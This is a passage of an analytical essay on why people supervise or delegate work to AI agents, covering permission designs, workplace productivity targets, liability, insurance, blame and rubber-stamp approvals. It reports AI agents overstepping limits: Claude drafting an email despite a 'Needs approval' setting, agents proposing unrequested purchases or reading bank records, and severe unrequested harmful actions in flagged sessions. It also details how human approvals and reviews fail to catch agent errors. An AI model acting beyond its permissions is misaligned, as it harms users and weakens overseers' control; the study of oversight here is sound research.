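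These users' choices also depended on the options available to them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that users mostly had to choose between frequent approval requests and an automated reviewer over which they had little control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for the browser. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an optional automated reviewer, but users had to turn it on for all of a session's tools or none.

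A person who turned off Claude Code's checks in the spring may therefore have wanted something in between and not found it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 56.1% of 107 software practitioners surveyed wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One respondent wanted to confine an agent to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention. In a usage log, that person might appear to want more freedom for the agent, even though they would happily give it less in exchange for fewer interruptions.

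In the same survey, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than preference. They are writing about people who click "allow", but the warning applies at least as well to people who write a rule so they can stop clicking.

The setting a user picks may not describe what happens. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval", where the only other options were "Always allow" and "Blocked". Claude still created an email draft without asking, which a record of settings would count as supervised use. It had apparently inferred permission from their request.

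### The same kind of task in different products

Product choice can affect delegation before anyone changes a setting. In the June 2026 comparison, Anthropic attributed most of Claude Code's higher autonomy to more delegation on the same tasks. It found this gap for 26 of 31 kinds of output, including a gap of 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets.

Requests for blog posts and articles were similar across products, but the median session that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork and a single human prompt in Claude Code. Some of this difference comes from how the products work. A chat model usually writes a draft and waits, so every revision takes another message. A coding agent can open a folder of notes, write a draft, check it against a style guide and revise it before it stops. The 13 rounds may mean that the writer cared about every paragraph, or only that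 the writer had no other way to get a finished article in a chat window.

Better models don't seem to explain the whole gap between Claude Code and Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But much of the gap between the products remained when the comparison was limited to Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product is likely more important than the model.

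That conclusion is reasonable as far as the model goes, but it doesn't isolate the product's effect, because people choose which product to open. Someone who writes blog posts in a tool made for programmers may already have a template, a folder of sources and a habit of giving complete instructions, so she might send one long prompt in chat too. Writers who want to argue over each sentence will tend to stay in chat. Comparing the same person's blog posts in both products would help, though she may still take her routine posts to the agent and keep the delicate ones for chat. Researchers would have to assign the product at random to measure its effect cleanly.

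### When a manager sets the goal

At work, people often don't control how they use AI. Administrators can set Claude Code's starting mode for everyone or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, one of the customers Anthropic describes, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. In a usage record, that decision could look like hundreds of people coming to trust the AI more in the same week.

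Employers also set expectations about whether to use AI at all. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. An engineer who starts using an agent under those conditions may be doing so to keep her job, so her choice doesn't show that she wants to delegate work to it.

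Their own study follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to double productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. The company paid for the tools and set no usage limits.

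By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the target, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

The timing gives some support to reading those figures as enthusiasm for AI. Output barely changed when the target was announced, but it rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI and continued to rise as they used it more. Developers who only wanted to look compliant could also have spent well under $856 a month. But they weren't spending their own money, so the figure doesn't show how much they valued the work. The study also wasn't designed to explain why developers adopted AI. It compares each developer before and after adoption with colleagues in the same months, which deliberately removes pressures that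 everyone shared, including the target. He and colleagues describe the target as the catalyst for a wave of adoption but don't estimate its separate effect.

Non-adoption is hard to interpret too. The main analysis includes 113 developers who never adopted Cursor or Claude Code, the two tools with usage logs. Some may have refused, while others may have left the company before the target existed, since the data start a year and a half earlier.

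A target can also lead people to supervise less without changing how much they value supervision. In the delegation rule, it raises c, the cost of reviewing. A developer who spends an hour checking an agent's code finishes fewer pull requests that month, and her manager now counts them. If that adds $3 to the $10 cost of reviewing in the worked example, the total of $13 exceeds the $12 that reviewing is worth to her, so she stops doing it.

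He et al. found less human review as volume grew, although the reviewers were coworkers, not the people who had delegated the work. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a review in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so company policy determined that those would have no human reviewer.

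The company's developers reviewed more pull requests even as the share they reviewed fell. If the review shares and the volumes start from the same baseline, they reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before. The share fell because the agents' output grew faster than the number of people available to review it. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

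## Liability and the cost of being blamed

Liability enters the delegation rule through λ, the chooser's share of the harm from an error. In the worked example, a $10 review made $50 worth of correct work 8 percentage points more likely. If an error does $200 of harm in total, the chooser will supervise the AI if they bear more than 37.5% of that harm and let it work unsupervised if they bear less.

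Several things determine λ, and they can change independently. A court can make a company pay for its software's mistakes. A profession can hold its members to duties that a contract can't remove. An insurer can cover part of a loss or refuse to. A manager can blame employees for errors even when they aren't legally liable.

### What the law puts on companies

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out refunds for completed travel. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline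 had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows why a company can't expect to avoid liability by blaming its software. It is weaker evidence that liability makes companies supervise their AI, because a company that is fully liable for an AI's errors can still find it cheaper to pay for them than to prevent them. If one conversation in 10,000 led to an award of this size, the cost would be about eight cents per conversation, much less than paying someone to read each answer before the customer sees it.

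The EU's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

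Article 14 doesn't generally require a human to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a company could let the AI run with a trained person ready to step in, though whether that person provides real oversight is a separate legal question.

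These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. In July 2026 the EU postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. Article 14 therefore can't explain much of the supervision in usage records from 2025 and 2026, except where companies prepared early.

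### Professional duty

A professional can lose her standing over an error that does her client little direct harm, so her own λH may still be high. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI* (2026) describes an English example, *Cornwall Council v M and F*. A local council wanted care orders for three children, and an independent social worker wrote expert reports for the court. She later explained that Microsoft's Copilot had generated one entire report from her notes, but maintained that the opinions were hers.

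Two of her reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafting, including a remark that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. The Family Court took this as a sign of inadequate human oversight. It also found that her evidence lacked rigour, and declined to give it significant weight.

She owed a duty to the court when she filed the reports, but she still missed the comments. One case can't show how often professional duty fails to prevent such mistakes, because courts have no reason to write about experts who check their reports carefully.

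### What insurers will pay for

Insurance lowers λ for the policyholder. Suppose a policy pays 60% of the $100 that an error costs the person in the worked example. Their share falls to $40 and reviewing becomes worth 0.08 × $90 = $7.20, so they stop paying $10 for it. If the insurer excludes AI errors, they start reviewing again.

Insurers both restricted and expanded cover for AI risks during 2025 and 2026. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them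 at that time.

Other insurers have begun to sell the missing cover. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The policy might pay out, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, according to the Financial Times. The customer still bears the losses from the expected 5% error rate, so it has almost as much reason to review ordinary work as it would without the policy.

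An insurer can also make human review a condition of cover. The customer would then supervise because the contract requires it, so the supervision would not meet the authority condition for revealing a preference. There seem to be no public figures on how many firms have accepted the new exclusions, or on whether any of those firms then increased human review.

### Blame inside a firm

An employee who would be blamed for an AI's errors may check its decisions even when her company would rather she didn't, because the company pays for her time. Suppose a check takes $10 of paid time and raises the chance of a correct decision by 8 percentage points. The company gains $50 from a correct decision and loses $50 from an error, so the check is worth $8 to it, less than the $10 it pays. The employee minds the effort of checking as much as losing $2. If she would mind the damage to her reputation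 from an error as much as losing $40, the check is worth $3.20 to her, so she does it.

A case from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the study of 58 business customers, may be an example. According to Inc. Russia, staff at one company still spent more than ten minutes checking individual applications after automation had made two minutes enough. *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times, apparently describes the same company. An agent analysed each application against company policy and passed it to a human reviewer. Managers wanted each reviewer to handle twice as many cases and had cut the next year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. They considered gift cards as an incentive.

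The reviewers may have worked slowly because they feared blame for a bad approval, or to protect jobs, which is how Inc. Russia presents it. Reviewers who fear blame should spend longest on the applications where a mistake is most likely to be traced back to them, while reviewers protecting jobs have a reason to be slow on every application.

Monitoring can strengthen the fear of blame because it makes errors easier to trace. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* reports that the Anthropic study links top-down automation to fears of workplace surveillance, and that one executive spoke of a "panopticon effect". An employee who thinks her manager can see every approval has more reason to check each one or avoid the system.

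A new tool can also change who is responsible. In another of the study's cases, a developer at a law firm built an agent in less than a week for conflict checks, which look for clashes between the interests of a firm's clients. According to 自由時報, the new process gave the conflicts staff complex cases that lawyers had previously handled. The staff objected, and the firm went back to the old process. They may have objected because a missed conflict is serious for a law firm and they would have been responsible for more of the difficult judgments, though they may simply have disliked the extra work.

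### Delegating to avoid blame

Fear of blame can also make people delegate. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested this with groups of four people. The first could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to herself and a second person, and 1 point each to the other two. She could instead let the second person choose. Afterwards, one of the two people at risk of getting 1 point could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

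The first person received most of the punishment when she chose the unfair split herself. If she delegated the decision and the second person chose the unfair split, most of the punishment fell on him, even though she could easily have foreseen his choice. People also delegated much more often when punishment was possible, so avoiding blame seems to have been a strong motive for delegating.

The delegation rule can allow for this if λ depends on whether the person reviewed the work. Call the chooser's share λ₁ for unreviewed errors and λ₂ for errors that survive her review. She delegates when

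c > θ + (q − p)V + (1 − p)λ₁H − (1 − q)λ₂H.

With a total harm of $200 and the other values as before, reviewing is worth these amounts to someone who places no value on control:

| Share of harm if unreviewed | Share of harm if reviewed | Worth of reviewing | Choice at a cost of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | One half | $12 | Supervise |
| One quarter | One half | $7 | Delegate |
| One quarter | All | $5 | Delegate |
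| Three quarters | One half | $17 | Supervise |

If colleagues accept "the AI got it wrong" as an excuse, the value of reviewing falls from $12 to $7. Making reviewers fully responsible for whatever they sign lowers it further, to $5, because an error they didn't review still costs them less than one they reviewed and missed. A firm that wants more supervision has to make skipping the review cost the employee at least as much as reviewing and missing an error.

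The second person in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment could lose money, but an AI can't suffer a penalty. The blame would have to fall on someone else, such as the manager who bought the tool or the company that made it, or on no one. *Moffatt* suggests that courts won't let a company avoid liability to its customers by blaming its AI. An employee may have more success blaming the AI when she answers to her manager, particularly if the manager told her to use it.

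The more recent experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) tested delegation to machines. They paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so lying earned more. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they gave a machine explicit rules for what to report, about 75% were honest. When they only set the machine a goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

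The effect appeared whether or not people could choose to delegate, so it can't come only from dishonest people choosing to delegate. Vague instructions seem to make it easier to benefit from a lie without telling it. Alternatively, a dial with profit at one end may have made maximising profit seem acceptable in the task.

Köbis and colleagues show that people behave worse when they act through a machine, but not that they use machines to escape blame. Nobody in the die-roll task faced a lawsuit or an angry manager. The evidence that people delegate to avoid punishment comes mainly from experiments with human delegates, and it may not apply to an office where everyone knows who started the agent.

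A high rate of delegation among people who handle risky decisions wouldn't prove that they trust the AI. They might expect it to make more mistakes than they would, but delegate anyway because others wouldn't see those mistakes as theirs.

### The obstacles that companies named

For *Working with AI*, Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews and examined about 300 uses of AI. Inc. Russia gives the number of times that interviewees mentioned several obstacles:

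| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Volume of AI output that people have to check | 49 |
| Staff resistance | 43 |
| Expert review and testing | 42 |
| Client scepticism | 13 |
| Regulatory limits | 4 |

These counts are some evidence that regulation isn't the main thing holding companies back. The industries included finance, law and medicine, where we would expect interviewees to mention regulatory obstacles often if they were stopping many projects. But four mentions of regulation don't show that liability is unimportant.

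Most liability doesn't come from rules about AI. A law firm that misses a filing deadline can face a negligence claim whether a person or a program missed it. A partner who reads every AI draft to avoid such a claim would probably describe this to an interviewer as expert review, not regulation. If liability were the reason for only one in ten of the 42 mentions of expert review, those mentions would equal the entire count for regulation. Some client scepticism may also be about who pays when the work is wrong.

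Staff resistance could also include fear of blame, as the conflict-check case suggests. Even the volume of output is an obstacle only because people care about errors; otherwise they could leave most of it unread. They may care because they would be liable or because they want the work to be right, and a count of mentions can't separate these reasons.

The attention that reviewing takes is a strong rival explanation. Wilmers and colleagues found that non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. In August 2026, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the delegation rule, a growing volume of output raises the total burden of reviewing without changing λ. In the customer study, according to Inc. Russia, checking cancelled out the time saved in 5% of uses, or about 15 of the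 300.

The choice of companies may also hide liability concerns. As TechRadar points out, the study covers only organisations that adopted Claude and kept using it. A hospital whose lawyers rejected an AI tool before anyone used it wouldn't be in the sample. Even at companies in the sample, people may talk mostly about projects that got far enough to run into other problems.

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study, provides some evidence of this earlier stage. It draws on interviews with technical leaders, managers and workers at more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. After ChatGPT appeared, many organisations' legal departments told staff not to use it on company networks, and some firms blocked it. The companies worried about unreliable answers and about confidential data turning up in a response to a competitor.

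Most of those bans were temporary, and they were partly a response to worries about leaks rather than mistakes, so they don't show how much liability matters now. Armstrong and Shah also found that companies deployed AI in very different ways and that their employees had considerable discretion over how to use it. That suggests that factors other than formal rules could explain much of how AI is used. The study doesn't depend on one AI company's customer list, but Google's Digital Future Initiative helped fund it.

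### Evidence that would isolate liability

The best evidence would come from a change in who is liable for errors while the AI, the task and the effort of review stay the same. English civil courts may soon provide such a change. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, published its final report on AI in court documents in November 2026. It recommends that experts make a declaration when AI generates or influences the substance of their reports, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. For documents that lawyers draft, such as pleadings, Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) describes broad agreement that no further AI-specific rules are needed.

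If the courts adopt the declaration for experts, researchers could compare how experts and lawyers review AI drafts before and after it takes effect. The declaration would make experts' use of AI easier to discover, so they could expect worse consequences from an error even though the AI hadn't changed. If experts then spent more time reviewing and lawyers didn't, fear of blame would be a likely cause. Some experts might stop using AI, so researchers would have to count them too. The council's proposal for ordinary witnesses would be a poor test because it is closer to a ban. Those witnesses would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements.

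The EU's revised Product Liability Directive offers another way to study how liability affects delegation. It makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm from defective software, including AI, that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. Because manufacturers bear this liability, any effect might appear first in product defaults. A rise in approval requests in the EU but not elsewhere would point to the directive. If companies changed their products everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions, this comparison would miss the effect.

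Insurance renewals could also help, because firms renew on different dates and so would become subject to the new AI exclusions at different times. But insurers decide which customers get an exclusion, and may choose those whose AI use already worries them.

The cleanest test would be for an AI company to offer a random half of its business customers a contract that covers losses from unreviewed errors on certain tasks, up to a fixed amount. The company would compare how often each half reviews the AI's work. Some customers might take the offer as a sign that the AI had become more accurate, so the company would need to ask both halves how likely they think an error is. If both halves gave the same estimates and the half offered the contract reviewed less, the difference would measure how much of their supervision came from having to pay for mistakes.

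## When human approval is only nominal

People can approve an AI's action without checking it, perhaps to satisfy an employer's rule or to dismiss a dialog box. An approval is nominal if the person would also have approved a bad action. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of temporary files and the user clicks "yes". Her approval was nominal if she would have clicked "yes" even if the folder had held the only copy of her thesis. The usage record shows the same click whether her approval was real or nominal.

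When human approval is only nominal, review does not change the chance that the work is right. In the delegation rule, this means that q, the chance that work is right after review, equals p, the chance that it is right without review. The record then shows supervised use, but the AI's errors take effect as often as under full delegation.

### Approval rates

A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and someone who never reads them approves 100%.

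Let b be the share of requests that are bad, d the share of bad requests that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of good requests that she rejects. Her rejection rate is bd + (1 − b)f. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which gives a rejection rate of 3%. Very different reviewers could produce that figure:

| Bad requests (b) | Bad ones rejected (d) | Good ones rejected (f) | Approval rate |
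|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 1% | 60% | 2.4% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 3% | 97% |

The reviewer in the top row catches every bad request. The one in the bottom row catches none, but she still rejects some good requests, perhaps because she has changed her mind about the task.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but says that such a high approval rate suggests many users click through reflexively. It notes that users, by contrast, reject 39% of plans, the outlines Claude presents before starting work. This shows that users don't approve everything Claude shows them, but not that they read plans more carefully than prompts. Users may reject a safe plan, for example because it would rewrite a file they like as it is. If users have good reason to reject a far larger share of plans than commands, they would do so even if they read both equally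 carefully.

### Planting a dangerous command

A researcher can find d only by planting requests she knows are bad and counting how many people reject them. For Anthropic's study, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, because only the prompt's text had changed.

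Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier, which became the default reviewer that month, blocked 89% of the same commands and missed only six that a tester caught.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect if people tire of prompts. But part of it could be a composition effect, if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

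The 13.6% also comes from an artificial setting. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. In the delegation rule, their λH was close to zero, which gave them little reason to read carefully. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, but they didn't know which behavior the study measured. The lack of stakes probably had a larger effect. If so, developers would catch more than 13.6% on projects they care about.

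Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. Its announcement doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected safe commands in the experiment. We can't fully compare the two without those rates, because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by rejecting all commands, including the safe ones.

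Anthropic also looked at real work, where users did have something to lose. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. If the grading is right, manual approval let some serious harm through. The comparison between the two modes is weaker evidence, because users may choose manual approval for their riskiest work.

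### Approving what nobody asked for

People can also read a request and knowingly approve something that goes beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were "overreach", such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

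One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer passed to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Overreach actions that went ahead | Number that users had approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 59.6% | 96 | 96 |
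| Automated reviewer, then user | 53.9% | 142 | 142 |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 148 | 133 |

In the first two groups, overreach could go ahead only if a user approved it. Users in the third group could have blocked it in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

Many of these approvals were probably real decisions. People who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and only 40.3% of the overreach, whereas someone clicking without reading would have approved both at the same rate. They also distinguished between kinds of overreach. In that group, 88.2% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 20.6% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some of those who approved the call may have wanted it made.

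The same reviewers would look careless if we knew only their approval rate. If overreach made up one request in 100, and they approved each kind of request at the same rate as before, they would approve about 94% of all requests while still blocking about 60% of the overreach.

The difference between 59.6% and 13.6% suggests that catch rates depend heavily on the setting. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and made at most 18 decisions, while the coding testers had to recognise danger in a command, sometimes after dozens of prompts. Neither group had anything of their own at stake.

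Prompts that are hard to understand also cause trouble in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, users had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. In 80, they had set the agent to run without asking.

Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, even though the group that wrote its own rules blocked the least overreach. So we can't tell whether people's approvals are nominal by asking them whether they feel in control. Approval prompts may even satisfy a wish for control without giving much protection. Similarly, people accepted a forecasting algorithm more readily when they could adjust its answer slightly. If so, people who prefer control would keep the prompts but might not check what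 they approve.

### Automation bias

Psychologists were studying automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on machines, long before AI agents existed. To measure it, researchers can ask people for a judgment, show them incorrect machine advice, and see whether they abandon a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, explains that this method separates automation bias from other errors, such as those made by people who never knew the answer.

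The bias toward accepting an AI's answer can be small. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. People switched to the AI's incorrect answer in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. But they had committed to their own answer before seeing the AI's. A permission prompt shows the agent's choice first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people agree with an AI more readily when they see its decision before forming their own.

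Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Rejecting an agent's command often takes extra work too, because the user then has to explain what to do instead.

People don't always defer more as time passes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who changed their decisions in response to a risk-scoring tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. It also cites an experiment by Green and Chen, in which an algorithm's risk score did not make people's pretrial decisions more accurate. A human and a machine together may therefore do no better than the human alone, even if the human reads everything.

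Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI also erodes the skills that oversight requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to take over. If this applies to agents, catch rates could fall over months of use as well as within a session. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

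### Counting nominal approvals as automation

Suppose an agent takes 40% of its actions without approval and a human approves the other 60%. The share of actions that are effectively automated is 40% if every approval is real and 100% if every approval is nominal. The approval record alone can't show where in that range the true share falls.

Effective automation is u + (1 − u)(1 − r), where u is the share of actions that run without approval and r is the share of approvals that are real. The next table uses the catch rates from the two experiments as values for r.

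| Share of approvals that are real (r) | Effective automation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 59.6% (Yan, every action approved) | 64% |
| 13.6% (Anthropic, all testers) | 92% |
| 5% (Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts) | 97% |
| 0% | 100% |

The 92% is a crude estimate. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, so 13.6% is the share of testers who caught it, not the share of approvals that involved a real check. A tester who missed the command might have read the other prompts properly, or might have read the dangerous one closely without seeing the danger.

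People also don't spread their attention evenly. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, the approvals that matter most are more likely than the average one to involve actual review. But people may overestimate their own care. While 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they have become less careful over time.

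Nominal approvals can also distort trends. Suppose the share of actions that run unapproved rises from 40% to 70%, perhaps because the product's default has changed. Recorded automation rises by 30 points. If only 13.6% of approvals were real, effective automation rises by about four points, from 92% to 96%, because most of the lost approvals would have caught nothing. With Yan's figure of 59.6%, it rises by about 18 points. Effective automation can also rise with no change in the record if people keep clicking "yes" but stop reading.

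The same caution applies to a widely quoted finding from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents, that 73% of tool calls "appear to have a human in the loop in some way". Claude classified these calls too, and it sometimes counted a human where there was none. For example, it mistook a customer whose message an agent was moderating for someone directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

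Even a correct label doesn't show that the human would have stopped a bad action. Effective automation could range from about 27%, if everyone in that 73% would have stopped one, to 100%, if no one would have. It could fall below 27% if customers review the work later in their own systems.

### Oversight that moves elsewhere

Someone who clicks through permission prompts may still supervise the agent in other ways. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. It cites the higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users as evidence. It also found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so someone who reviews the work later could in principle undo most mistakes.

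Interviews with developers support the idea that oversight takes several forms. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. These developers set limits on the agent in advance, planned work with it, watched it run, and reviewed what it had done. Among the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 50.5% said they constrain the agent beforehand. But 40.2% also said they sometimes let it run with little active monitoring.

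If this later oversight works, the estimate of 92% is too high. If people reviewing finished work catch half of the bad actions that nobody caught earlier, the share that escapes every human check falls to 46%. A software team can still do this review before the work takes effect, by inspecting code before merging it. But once an agent has emailed a customer, a review can only help the team correct the mistake.

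Reviews of finished work can be nominal too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed faults in code that passed the available checks. When they missed these faults, they were often highly confident. In earlier interviews for the same study, one person admitted to not looking at much of what the agent did "unless it is not working".

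Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Because the samples are small, the lack of improvement in accuracy is only weak evidence against the display.

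Plans seem a better place for oversight, since users reject so many of them, but a plan only describes what the agent is supposed to do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. A developer who does this could read every plan closely and still miss a mistake the agent makes when carrying one out.

Human oversight seems to move to other points in the work, and it probably works best where failures are easy to see. It is still unclear how much oversight remains after the move, because studies that plant errors to test whether people catch them are harder to find for plans and interruptions than for prompts and finished work.

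### Why firms keep approvals that catch little

A firm might keep a nominal human approval so that there is someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it.

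Suppose a sign-off takes ten cents' worth of an employee's time and catches nothing. The AI's work is wrong 10% of the time, and each error costs the firm $100, so the average loss is $10 per decision. If having an employee's name on the decision lets the firm avoid 2% of those losses, the sign-off saves 20 cents, twice what it costs. The firm has no financial reason to make the check slower and more careful unless that would prevent enough errors to pay for the extra time.

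Even if the firm stays legally liable, as Air Canada did for its chatbot, a manager can blame the employee who clicked "approve". Mitchell and colleagues say the burden of oversight now falls "almost entirely on users", who are told to double-check an agent's work but have few ways to do it.

Firms can also have good reasons to keep an approval that misses most errors. In the same example, a sign-off that catches and corrects 13.6% of errors saves $1.36 for ten cents of work. Other firms may keep approvals because a contract or an auditor requires them, or because nobody has measured how little they catch. Elish's idea explains why a firm might keep an approval it knows is empty, but not how many firms do.

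### How the law treats a human who follows the machine

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*. Mondaq lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If any human signature were enough to stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated, a nominal approval could remove the protection.

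The EU's Court of Justice took a stricter view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and supplies the scores to lenders. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because each lender decided independently. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

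The court noted that when the score was low, the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because the people there almost always followed the score.

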